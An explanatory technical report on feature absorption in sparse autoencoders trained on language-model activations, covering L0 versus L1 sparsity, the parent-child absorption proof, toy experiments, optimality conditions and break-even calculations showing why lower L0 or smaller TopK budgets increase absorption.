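# Why lowering L0 increases feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

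## What are sparse autoencoders, L0 and feature absorption?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long vector of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a short list of active units, in the hope that a person can say what each unit stands for. L0 is the average length of that list. Lowering L0 shortens the description but tends to cause a fault that *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named feature absorption. When one concept implies another, the autoencoder can use one fewer unit by storing the general concept inside the unit for the specific one. The general unit then fails to fire on some cases where it should. For example, a unit for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because the unit for "short" already includes that information.

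### Features as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a vector for each token, called an activation, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries. Individual entries are usually hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things.

Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A feature is a concept that the model represents, such as "noun" or "starts with C". The activation vector for a token is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) suggests that the activation for the token "Canada" is a sum of directions for features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

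This assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, may not cover everything a model represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that some models arrange days and months in a circle, which takes a plane instead of a single direction. However, a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated features that each have a single direction. Absorption occurs even when the assumption holds perfectly, so we can understand it without considering possible exceptions.

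A space of $n$ dimensions can represent more than $n$ features if their directions overlap slightly. Only $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it. If most features are absent most of the time, the interference is usually small, and a nonlinear readout can filter out much of it.

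Shi and colleagues consider the smallest possible case, where two features share a single dimension. The first feature pushes the activation to +1 and the second to −1, so the sign shows which feature is present, and zero means neither is. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero. If each appears independently in 5% of inputs, that happens on one input in 400.

Elhage and colleagues call this packing of more features than dimensions superposition, and it is the reason for using an autoencoder. A set of $n$ axes is too small to give every feature its own axis, so a method for finding the features needs more than $n$ candidate directions and has to rely on only a few of them being active at once.

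### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of the activation, $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and the number of latents is the autoencoder's width. The width is usually several times the dimension of $x$, and commonly used autoencoders have from about 4,000 to a million latents. The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a variant of it. A latent fires on an input when its value is above zero.

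Each latent therefore has two sets of weights. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, together with its bias, determines when the latent fires. Its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Ideally, both correspond to the same feature, but the equations don't require this, and absorption depends on the two being able to differ.

This report distinguishes between "features" and "latents". Features belong to the language model, and nobody has a list of them. Training a sparse autoencoder produces latents, each of which may or may not match a feature. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which makes feature absorption hard to describe.

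Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms. In the standard form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in $z$, with weight $\lambda$. Training holds the decoder columns at a fixed length. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

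No term in this loss measures whether a latent makes sense to a person, so sparsity serves as a proxy. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme case in which this proxy fails. An autoencoder of unlimited width with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by using a separate latent for each one, and still offer no insight.

### L0 and L1

To find L0, count the latents with nonzero values on one input, then average that count over many inputs. The L1 norm, written $\|z\|_1$ in the loss above, adds up the sizes of the values instead. The two can disagree. Take an autoencoder with three latents and three possible outputs:

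| Latent values $z$ | Active latents | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 3.5 |
| (1.5, 0, 0.25) | 2 | 1.75 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 3 | 1.2 |

Halving every value in the first row gives the second row, which has half the L1 norm but still two active latents. The last row has the smallest L1 norm but the most active latents. L0 is an average over inputs, so it need not be a whole number. An autoencoder that gave the first output on half of its inputs and the last on the other half would have an L0 of 2.5.

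L0 directly measures sparsity by counting the active latents, but it is hard to train against, so the L1 norm is used in the loss instead. Training makes small changes to the weights by following the slope of the loss. L0 has no useful slope because it stays constant until a latent switches off, then drops by one. The L1 norm falls smoothly as a latent weakens. However, it also penalises strong activity in latents that should stay on, a side effect that several later designs try to remove.

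Researchers control L0 either directly or indirectly. In some autoencoders, the designer chooses a number $k$, and the network keeps only the $k$ largest latents. In others, the designer lowers L0 by raising the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, but must measure the trained autoencoder to find out how far L0 fell, and may have to train several to get close to a target. "Lowering L0" can therefore mean reducing $k$ or raising $\lambda$. The four main architectures are the L1 autoencoder, which uses the loss above; the Gated autoencoder, which separates whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires; TopK, which sets $k$ directly; and JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent.

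Most sparse autoencoders that people try to interpret have an L0 between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing new designs at several L0 values in that range, because many measures of quality change with sparsity, and two designs may score differently only because their L0 differs.

### Parent and child features

Two features form a hierarchy when one (the child) implies the other (the parent). The child is active only when the parent is, but the parent can be active without the child. For example, "pig" is a child of "mammal", and "red" is a child of "color" (Karvonen et al.). Features that only tend to occur together don't form a hierarchy in this strict sense. For example, "rain" and "umbrella" often appear in the same sentence, but neither implies the other.

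Many such pairs come from spelling. Whenever the feature "short" is present, so is "starts with S", and the activation contains both directions. Chanin and colleagues describe two ways a pair of latents can represent this.

| Code | Latent | Encoder detects | Decoder writes | Fires on "short"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | "starts with S" | "starts with S" | Yes |
| Ideal | 2 | "short" | "short" | Yes |
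| Absorbed | 1 | "starts with S", except "short" | "starts with S" | No |
| Absorbed | 2 | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" | Yes |

On the token "short", two latents fire in the ideal code and each contributes one direction, while in the absorbed code a single latent fires and contributes both. The sum is the same, so the reconstruction is equally good, but the absorbed code uses one fewer latent. On "sand" or "silver", the two codes behave identically, and latent 1 fires in both. Chanin and colleagues prove for a simple case that using fewer latents this way lowers the training loss.

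In feature absorption, the parent's latent doesn't fire on some inputs where the parent feature is present, and a child's latent carries the parent's direction instead. Both conditions are needed, because a latent can also fail to fire when its detector is poor or its threshold is too high. In partial absorption, a milder form, the parent's latent still fires alongside the child's but more weakly than it should.

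Absorption can be messier than the table shows. "Starts with S" is the parent of a feature for every word that begins with S, and any latent for one of those words may absorb it. Such latents are often token-aligned, meaning they fire on variants of one token, such as "short" and "SHORT". The general latent can then have exceptions that no one could predict from the concept itself. Karvonen and colleagues describe a hypothetical "starts with S" latent that works on 95% of the relevant tokens and fails on an arbitrary 5%.

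*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that a parent concept and its children, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", collapse into one shared direction. This is close to the reverse of the "short" case, because the specific concepts lose their separate representation, whereas in the "short" case the specific latent stays intact and the general one fails to fire on some inputs where it should. Results about one effect do not necessarily apply to the other.

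### How absorption differs from feature splitting

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, which Trenton Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. In splitting, a concept represented by one latent in a narrow autoencoder is represented by several more specific latents in a wider one. Chanin and colleagues found a clear example in Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 language models. One of these, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, splits "starts with L" between two latents. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with an uppercase L, such as "LIFT".

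A person can accurately describe what each of these two latents does. Anyone who wants the general concept can use both, since together they identify words beginning with L considerably better than either does alone. For some purposes the finer division may be preferable. The absorbed "starts with S" latent can't be repaired by combining latents in this way. Its natural description is wrong for "short", and the activating examples of the latent that fires in its place make that latent look specific to one word, with no sign that it also carries information about spelling. Chanin and colleagues therefore treat absorption as a harmful kind of splitting.

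The combined loss can favour splitting even where the data contain no finer structure to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data made of just two clusters, where the right answer is two features. A randomly constructed set of 1,000 latents scored better on the loss than the best set of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. A needlessly split latent may still represent what it appears to, whereas an absorbed latent misleads anyone who takes its apparent meaning at face value.

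### What a silent exception does to a detector

Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly and looking for what they share. If these are all harmful requests, they would infer that the latent detects harmful requests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that such examples show only where the latent fires, so they don't show the harmful requests it missed. Absorption causes misses of this kind. It lowers recall, the share of true cases on which the latent fires, but leaves precision, the share of firings that are correct, largely unchanged.

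Tian and colleagues measured how common such gaps are in a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents. They showed a language model the texts that activate a latent, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and recorded how many of these activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts does not seem to explain the missed firings. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. Tian and colleagues single out absorption as a case with a clear cause, but their method does not separate it from other causes of missed firings, so these counts include them all.

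An occasional gap matters little in a latent that tracks first letters. Chanin and colleagues are more concerned about latents that someone might use to monitor a language model for bias or deception, where the missed cases could be the important ones. Absorption also makes it harder to trace how a model computes something, because a concept that appears to have one latent may be spread over that latent and a long tail of others.

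Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a realistic task, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on labelled activations. It is not clear that absorption caused this. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team listed absorption and low sensitivity among the problems found with autoencoders, in an online exchange with Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. But Marks argued that even an autoencoder with perfect latents might not have generalised much better than an ordinary probe on a test of this kind.

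## Why does folding a parent feature into its child make a code sparser?

The ideal code and the absorbed code reconstruct "short" equally well, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty. To prove that the absorbed code has the lower penalty, Chanin and colleagues define a family of autoencoders for one parent feature and one child feature that ranges continuously from no absorption to full absorption. As absorption increases, the penalty keeps falling while reconstruction stays perfect.

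### The proof, step by step

Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's. The proof assumes that feature directions are orthogonal unit vectors and that every active feature has strength 1. The child never appears without the parent, so both features are present with probability $p_{11}$, only the parent is present with probability $p_{10}$, and otherwise neither is.

The autoencoder has one latent for each feature and no biases. A number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the parent the child's latent has absorbed:

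| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the ideal code, and setting $\delta = 1$ gives the absorbed one. In the absorbed code, the child's direction is subtracted from the parent latent's encoder direction, so the parent latent does not activate on "short". Tying the encoder and decoder weights would rule out this scheme.

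Each latent's value is the ReLU of the dot product of its encoder weights with the activation. The dot product of a feature direction with itself is 1, and with any other feature direction it is 0.

When only the parent is present, the parent's latent has the value 1 and the child's has the value 0, and the decoder writes $f_1$. When neither is present, both latents are silent and the decoder writes nothing. When both are present, the child's latent has the value 1, and the parent's has the value

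$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$$

The decoder then writes

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The parent's latent supplies $1-\delta$ of the parent's direction and the child's latent supplies the missing $\delta$, so the reconstruction is exact in all three cases for every value of $\delta$.

The hierarchy rules out a fourth kind of input, the child without its parent. On that input, the decoder would output $f_2 + \delta f_1$, and the extra $\delta f_1$ would give a squared error of $\delta^2$.

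The L1 cost is the sum of the latent values. It is $2-\delta$ when both features are present and 1 when only the parent is, so its expected value is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so that $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The expected sparsity penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption, a reduction of one sixth. The penalty falls at a constant rate of $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ rises, so training can move along this path from the ideal code to the absorbed one in small steps that each lower the loss.

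### Counting latents and fixing column lengths

The proof measures sparsity with the L1 norm, but L0 changes only when absorption is complete. In the example, the pair contributes 0.30 to L0 for every $\delta$ below 1 and 0.25 at $\delta = 1$, when the parent's latent stops firing alongside the child's. An L1 penalty can therefore push an autoencoder a long way towards absorption before L0 changes.

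The proof also lets the child's decoder column grow. Its length is $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, whereas training normally holds every column at length one, so part of the saving could be an artefact. To check, shrink the column back to length one and raise the child's latent by the same factor, so that the reconstruction doesn't change. The cost when both features are present becomes

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

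This still falls for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, though by less:

| $\delta$ | Parent's latent | L1 cost in the proof | L1 cost with unit-length columns | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

With the same probabilities as before, the expected penalty now falls by about a tenth, from 0.30 to about 0.27. The effect on L0 is the same, since rescaling a latent doesn't switch it on or off.

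The 1.41 is the square root of 2, the length of the vector $f_1 + f_2$. The ideal code reaches that point by going one unit along each of two perpendicular directions, while the absorbed code goes straight along the diagonal. By the triangle inequality, reaching a point with unit-length columns takes a total activity of at least the point's distance from the origin. Full absorption therefore has the lowest L1 penalty of any exact code for inputs made only of these two features, assuming no bias.

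An autoencoder can represent any two features that appear together with a single active latent, but this usually requires an additional latent. If each feature can also appear alone, the autoencoder needs one latent for the first, one for the second and one for the sum of their directions. In a hierarchy the child never appears without the parent, so the child's latent can point along that sum, which makes the code sparser without adding a latent.

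### A test with four features

The proof that training will favour absorption applies only to autoencoders whose weights take a particular form. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained small autoencoders with unrestricted weights. They generated artificial activations in 50 dimensions from four features at right angles to each other, each with a strength of 1. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each. The autoencoder had four latents and an L1 penalty, and it trained on 100 million activations.

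When the four features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them, and each latent's encoder weights and decoder column aligned with one true feature. Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, allowing feature 1 to appear only when feature 0 was present. Feature 1 still appeared on 5% of inputs overall.

This was enough to produce absorption. The latent for feature 0 still had the right decoder column, but its encoder now detected feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent. The latent for feature 1 still detected feature 1, but its decoder column was a mixture of features 0 and 1. Features 2 and 3 remained independent, and their latents were as accurate as before.

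The latent for feature 0 fires only when feature 0 is present, but it misses 20% of the inputs that contain it. Inputs contain 0.40 features on average but activate only 0.35 latents. The difference comes entirely from the 5% of inputs on which one latent represents two features.

This setup has as many latents as features, and the feature directions don't overlap, so neither a shortage of latents nor interference between features can explain the absorption. Only the hierarchy differs between the run that succeeded and the run that failed. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy autoencoder that has no L1 penalty and instead keeps a fixed average number of latents active.

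### When absorption is only partial

Real features vary in strength, and one concept rarely implies another without exception. Chanin and colleagues tested these two complications separately. In one variant, the strength of the parent, feature 0, varied around 1 with a variance of 0.1. In the other, all strengths stayed at 1, but the child, feature 1, appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The table gives sample inputs and the resulting latent values.

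| Variant | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Varying strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Varying strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 95% co-occurrence | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95% co-occurrence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 95% co-occurrence | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

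Both variants show partial absorption, in which the parent's latent is weaker when the child is present but usually still fires. The values closely match the formulas for unit-length columns. With $\delta = 0.78$, the formulas give $1 - 0.78 = 0.22$ for the parent's latent and $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$ for the child's, as in the second row. In the 95% variant, $\delta = 0.33$ gives 0.67 and 1.05. The total activity on these inputs is 1.49 and 1.72, compared with 2 for the ideal code.

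The two variants stop short of full absorption for different reasons. When the parent's strength varies, a single latent can't reproduce every combination of strengths, because its column fixes the ratio between parent and child. The child's latent always supplies about 0.78 of the parent, and the parent's latent adds 0.22 or 0.12 to bring the total to 1.00 or 0.90. When the parent's strength falls to 0.75, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much. The parent's latent can't subtract the excess because latent values are never negative, so it stays at zero.

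In the 95% variant, the inputs on which the child appears alone limit absorption. The child's column now contains some of the parent, and no other latent can remove it, so at $\delta = 0.33$ the best possible reconstruction of the child alone has a squared error of about 0.1. Training balances this error on rare inputs against the lower penalty on common ones, and a stronger penalty favors more absorption.

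A strict hierarchy is therefore sufficient for absorption but not necessary. Partial absorption lowers the L1 norm on every input that contains both features, but lowers L0 only on those where the parent's latent reaches zero. A monitor that checks whether the latent is above zero would still detect the parent feature in most cases of partial absorption, but one with a higher threshold could miss it.

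### Features at any angle

The features in the proof and the toy experiments are all at right angles, which can't be true of a language model that represents more features than it has dimensions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a condition that applies at any angle. The condition is for dictionary learning, the older problem on which sparse autoencoders are based. Dictionary learning chooses unit-length columns and non-negative latent values to minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty. It has no encoder, so the latent values are optimised separately for each input.

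Dorrell asks what must be true of a solution that no small change can improve. For a parent and child, the important change is to reduce the parent's latent by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the child's value. The parent's latent can't become negative as a result, because it is on whenever the child's is. To keep the reconstruction the same, add $\varepsilon$ times the parent's column to the child's. If the angle between the columns is $\theta$, the child's column is now longer by about $\varepsilon\cos\theta$, and restoring it to length one raises the child's latent by the same proportion. For each unit of the child's activity, the total changes by

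$$-\varepsilon + \varepsilon\cos\theta = -\varepsilon(1-\cos\theta)$$

This is negative unless the two columns point in exactly the same direction ($\cos\theta = 1$). At any other angle, some absorption lowers the penalty, so a code in which the child's latent fires only alongside the parent's can't be optimal.

The general condition covers all latents at once. Take every input on which latent $d$ is off, and record the values $u$ of all the latents, each divided by its own average. Then

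$$1 - \cos\theta_d \in \text{convex hull of } \{u^{[i]} : z_d^{[i]} = 0\}$$

where $z_d^{[i]}$ is the value of latent $d$ on input $i$, and $\cos\theta_d$ lists the cosines between its column and each of the others. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the recorded points. For a single pair it is just the interval from the smallest recorded value to the largest.

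In the earlier example, the parent is on for 25% of inputs and the child for 5%. In the ideal code, the child's latent is always zero when the parent's is off, so the interval contains only 0. The columns are at right angles, so $1-\cos\theta$ is 1, which is outside the interval, and the condition fails. In the absorbed code, the child's latent fires on 5% of inputs, at 20 times its average value, and the parent's latent is off on all of them. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 20. The columns are 45 degrees apart, so $1-\cos\theta$ is 0.29, which is inside the interval, and the condition holds. It also holds with the roles reversed, where the interval runs from 0 to 5.

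Dorrell concludes that absorption stabilises a hierarchy by turning it into a set of mutually exclusive categories. For example, "starts with S" overlaps with "short", so it becomes "starts with S, except short". On this view, absorption is a form of feature splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Splitting follows from the diagonal shortcut. If an input activates two latents and there are latents to spare, a new latent pointing straight at that input gives the same reconstruction with less activity. In a very wide dictionary, this can continue until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent.

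Dorrell tested the condition on a standard L1 autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In a sample of about 65,000 tokens of the kind of web text used in training, about 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, and none of them violated it either.

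Pairs of latents can fail this test. When Dorrell applied the same autoencoder to activations from other layers, 22 pairs broke the condition at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, all of them strict hierarchies. Some pairs also failed on French text. For example, one latent responds to French loan words in English, such as "résumé", and another responds to "as" and "like". The two hardly ever fire together on the training text, but on French Wikipedia the first fires so widely that the second never fires without it.

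These results fit the theory but are weak evidence of absorption in particular. A pair can pass if the child's latent fires without the parent's on just one token, so a noisy latent could pass by accident, and ordinary feature splitting would pass too. The cutoffs also exclude rare latents, and a latent for one word such as "short" would normally fire on far fewer than one token in 500.

The theory also leaves out the encoder. A real autoencoder computes all its latent values with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, and often can't produce the values that dictionary learning would choose. The encoder's values are guaranteed to match those values when the columns are orthogonal, but not in general. Chanin and colleagues give encoder weights that work for their simple case. Dorrell shows that the objective rewards absorption for overlapping features, but doesn't show that a standard encoder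 can always produce the latent values it requires. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a code that satisfies it may not be optimal.

### Absorption as a place where training can stop

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the encoder but analyse the reconstruction error alone, without the sparsity penalty. Their analysis covers latents that output either zero or their input unchanged, as in ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. They find that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents match the real features. When there are more latents than features, many sets of weights reach zero error on their simplified loss, including some whose latents match no real feature. The $\delta$ family is a small example of the same problem, since the error is zero for every $\delta$ and only the penalty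 distinguishes its members.

Their explanation of absorption rests on partial minima. A partial minimum is a set of weights where changing the decoder alone can't reduce the error, and neither can changing the encoder alone without altering which features activate which latents. Their example has two features at right angles and two latents. One latent fires for both features and writes half of each, while the other never fires. The error is well above zero, but its gradient is zero for both the encoder and the decoder, so gradient descent can stall there.

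Tang and colleagues prove that such partial minima are common. If each feature activates exactly one latent, at least one latent responds to several features, and some encoder can produce this arrangement, then a partial minimum with that arrangement exists. Another theorem applies this to hierarchies. If one latent can respond to every breed of dog, then another encoder can give one breed, such as the Border Collie, its own latent and leave the original latent with the rest. The proof scales down the general latent's encoder weights until the breed with the weakest response falls below the firing threshold. This requires a threshold above zero, as in JumpReLU, because scaling down the weights of a plain ReLU latent with no bias never turns it off.

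Tang and colleagues' theorem explains absorption less directly than the $\delta$ proof. In their definition, the parent is present exactly when one of its children is, so it never appears alone, and the theorem doesn't require the Border Collie latent to carry a separate "dog" direction. The result is closer to incomplete feature splitting. The partial minima also have imperfect reconstruction, whereas the absorbed code for "short" is exact. The simplified loss, which is accurate only when features are extremely sparse, treats each feature separately, so it omits the inputs where parent and child appear together and absorption saves a latent. The theorem includes no sparsity penalty, so it can't explain why training would favour absorption over the ideal code. It also doesn't guarantee where gradient descent ends up, so how often training stops at one of these partial minima is unknown.

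## Why does a lower L0 produce more absorption?

The proof by Chanin and colleagues shows why training favours absorption, but not why a lower L0 should produce more of it. In the proof, absorption reduces the sparsity penalty and adds no reconstruction error, so full absorption gives the lowest loss at every positive penalty weight $\lambda$. In language models, however, Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in autoencoders with a lower L0.

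For absorption to rise gradually as L0 falls, something must hold it back when the pressure for sparsity is weak. The toy experiments with varying strengths and imperfect hierarchies suggest that this is reconstruction error. A single latent can't reproduce every combination of parent and child, so silencing the parent's latent adds some error. Absorption lowers the loss only when the benefit of not having to activate the parent's latent outweighs that error, and this benefit is larger at a lower L0.

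### When absorption pays for itself

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows when absorption lowers the loss. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. The parent's direction $f_1$ and the child's direction $f_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Whenever the child is present, it has strength 1 and its latent has the value 1.

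In a strict hierarchy, suppose the parent's strength has mean 1 and variance $s$. When both features are present, the ideal code uses two latents and makes no error, so its loss is $2\lambda$. The absorbed code uses only the child's latent, whose decoder column is $f_2 + f_1$. If the parent's actual strength is $m$, the reconstruction is off by $m-1$, so the squared error averages $s$. The absorbed code's average loss is therefore $\lambda + s$, and absorption gives the lower loss when $\lambda > s$.

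Now keep the parent's strength at 1, but let a fraction $q$ of the child's appearances occur without the parent. Suppose the child's column is $f_2 + c f_1$. When the parent's latent is inactive, the squared error is $(1-c)^2$ if both features are present and $c^2$ if the child is alone. The average error is lowest at $c = 1-q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. The absorbed code uses one fewer latent only when both features are present, which is a fraction $1-q$ of the child's appearances. Absorption therefore gives a lower loss when $(1-q)\lambda > q(1-q)$, or $\lambda > q$.

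If a pair has both complications, the two costs add up:

$$\lambda > s + q$$

The child's frequency doesn't appear in this condition, because both the saving and the error occur only when the child is present. A rare word and a common one therefore have the same break-even point, provided that each has its own latent. If the parent's average strength is $\mu$ instead of 1, the second cost becomes $q\mu^2$, so weak parents are easier to absorb. The condition applies only up to $\lambda = 1$, because above that a parent of strength 1 isn't worth a latent even when it appears alone.

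The thresholds are lower if the child's latent can vary in value. The absorbed column points along the diagonal between the two directions, so changing the latent's value moves the reconstruction along that diagonal, which removes about half of the squared error. The threshold falls from 0.1 to about 0.049 with $s = 0.1$ and no exceptions, and from 0.05 to about 0.026 with $q = 0.05$ and no variation in strength. If the strengths of parent and child are always proportional, a single latent can match both exactly, and any positive penalty favours absorption again.

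As $\lambda$ rises, absorption can lower the loss on some inputs before it does so on all of them. If the child's column carries a little less of the parent than usual, the parent's latent can fire to make up the shortfall. A shortfall of size $t$ adds $t^2$ to the loss, while firing the latent adds $\lambda$, so the latent should stay off whenever $t < \sqrt{\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it should stay off for shortfalls of up to 0.1, and at $\lambda = 0.04$ for shortfalls of up to 0.2. Even for a single pair, the parent's latent can therefore miss more cases as the penalty rises. Once $\lambda > s + q$, turning it off on every joint input gives a lower loss than the ideal code.

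An L1 penalty makes the change smoother still. Take the $\delta$ family from the proof and again let the child appear alone a fraction $q$ of the time. For each appearance of the child, absorption adds an average error of $q\delta^2$ and saves $(1-q)\lambda\delta$ in penalty. The loss is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{(1-q)\lambda}{2q}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $q = 0.05$, the best $\delta$ is 0.19 at $\lambda = 0.02$ and about 0.48 at $\lambda = 0.05$, and full absorption is best from about $\lambda = 0.105$ upwards. Holding the columns at length one reduces the saving, so the same degree of absorption takes a stronger penalty.

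### Many pairs with different thresholds

A language model has many hierarchies, and their break-even points will differ. Suppose an autoencoder has the five parent-child pairs below, with made-up values for $s$ and $q$, and the two features in each pair appear together on 2% of inputs.

| Pair | Variance of parent's strength, $s$ | Child's appearances without parent, $q$ | Break-even $\lambda$ |
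|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

At $\lambda = 0.02$, full absorption lowers the loss only for pair A. At $\lambda = 0.08$ it does so for A, B and C, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ for all five. Each pair switches to absorption at a single threshold value of $\lambda$, so the number of absorbed pairs rises in steps. With thousands of pairs, the steps would look like a smooth curve. Its shape depends on how the thresholds are distributed, which nobody has measured in a language model.

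In this example, each absorbed pair lowers L0 by 0.02, so a low L0 is partly a result of absorption. The rest of the fall comes from weak features that lose their latents altogether, since a feature of strength $a$ keeps its latent only while $a^2 > \lambda$. A higher penalty causes both effects, so absorption and a low L0 appear together.

### What a freed latent is worth under a fixed budget

A TopK autoencoder limits each input to $k$ active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty, so training minimises the reconstruction error alone. Absorption can still reduce this error, because it frees a latent to represent another feature. If the features are at right angles, the freed latent reduces the error by the squared strength of the strongest feature that the code would otherwise leave out. This value replaces $\lambda$ in the break-even condition.

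In this example, an input has six active features. The parent and child each have strength 1, and the other four have strengths 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The ideal code keeps the $k$ strongest. The last column of the table lists which of the five pairs would be past their break-even point if all their inputs looked like this one.

| Budget $k$ | Strongest feature left out | Value of a freed latent | Pairs for which absorption pays |
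|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | 0 | None |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | A, B |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | All five |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | All five |

When $k = 6$, the code already represents every feature, so freeing a latent has no benefit. When $k = 5$, a freed latent could recover only the faintest feature, which doesn't justify much extra error elsewhere. Each further cut forces the code to leave out a stronger feature, so the benefit of freeing a latent can only rise as $k$ falls. Lowering $k$ therefore has the same effect as raising $\lambda$.

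### A toy autoencoder with slightly too few latents per input

Chanin and colleagues used a BatchTopK autoencoder in the toy experiment that showed absorption without an L1 penalty. This variant of TopK keeps the largest latent values across a batch of inputs, so each input uses $k$ latents on average, but an input with many active features can use more than an input with few. A very small autoencoder fails to learn the correct features if $k$ is too large for its size, so the experiment used 12 features at right angles to each other instead of the earlier four. All features had strength 1.

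The parent was present on 40% of inputs. The child was present on 60% of those and never without the parent, which makes 24% of all inputs. The other ten features appeared independently, each on 15% of inputs. The true L0 was therefore

$$0.4 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$$

With a budget of $k = 2$, slightly less than the data required, the autoencoder clearly absorbed the parent feature into the child's latent. According to Chanin and colleagues, this happened because absorption leaves more of the budget for other features, which improves reconstruction.

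The ideal code needs an average of 2.14 latents per input, so with a budget of 2 it must leave out at least 0.14 features per input on average. Each feature has strength 1, so the average squared error is at least 0.14. Full absorption uses one fewer latent on the 24% of inputs that contain both parent and child, which lowers the average to 1.90 latents and fits the budget with no error. Absorption adds no error here because the parent's strength never varies and the child never appears alone, so $s$ and $q$ are both zero.

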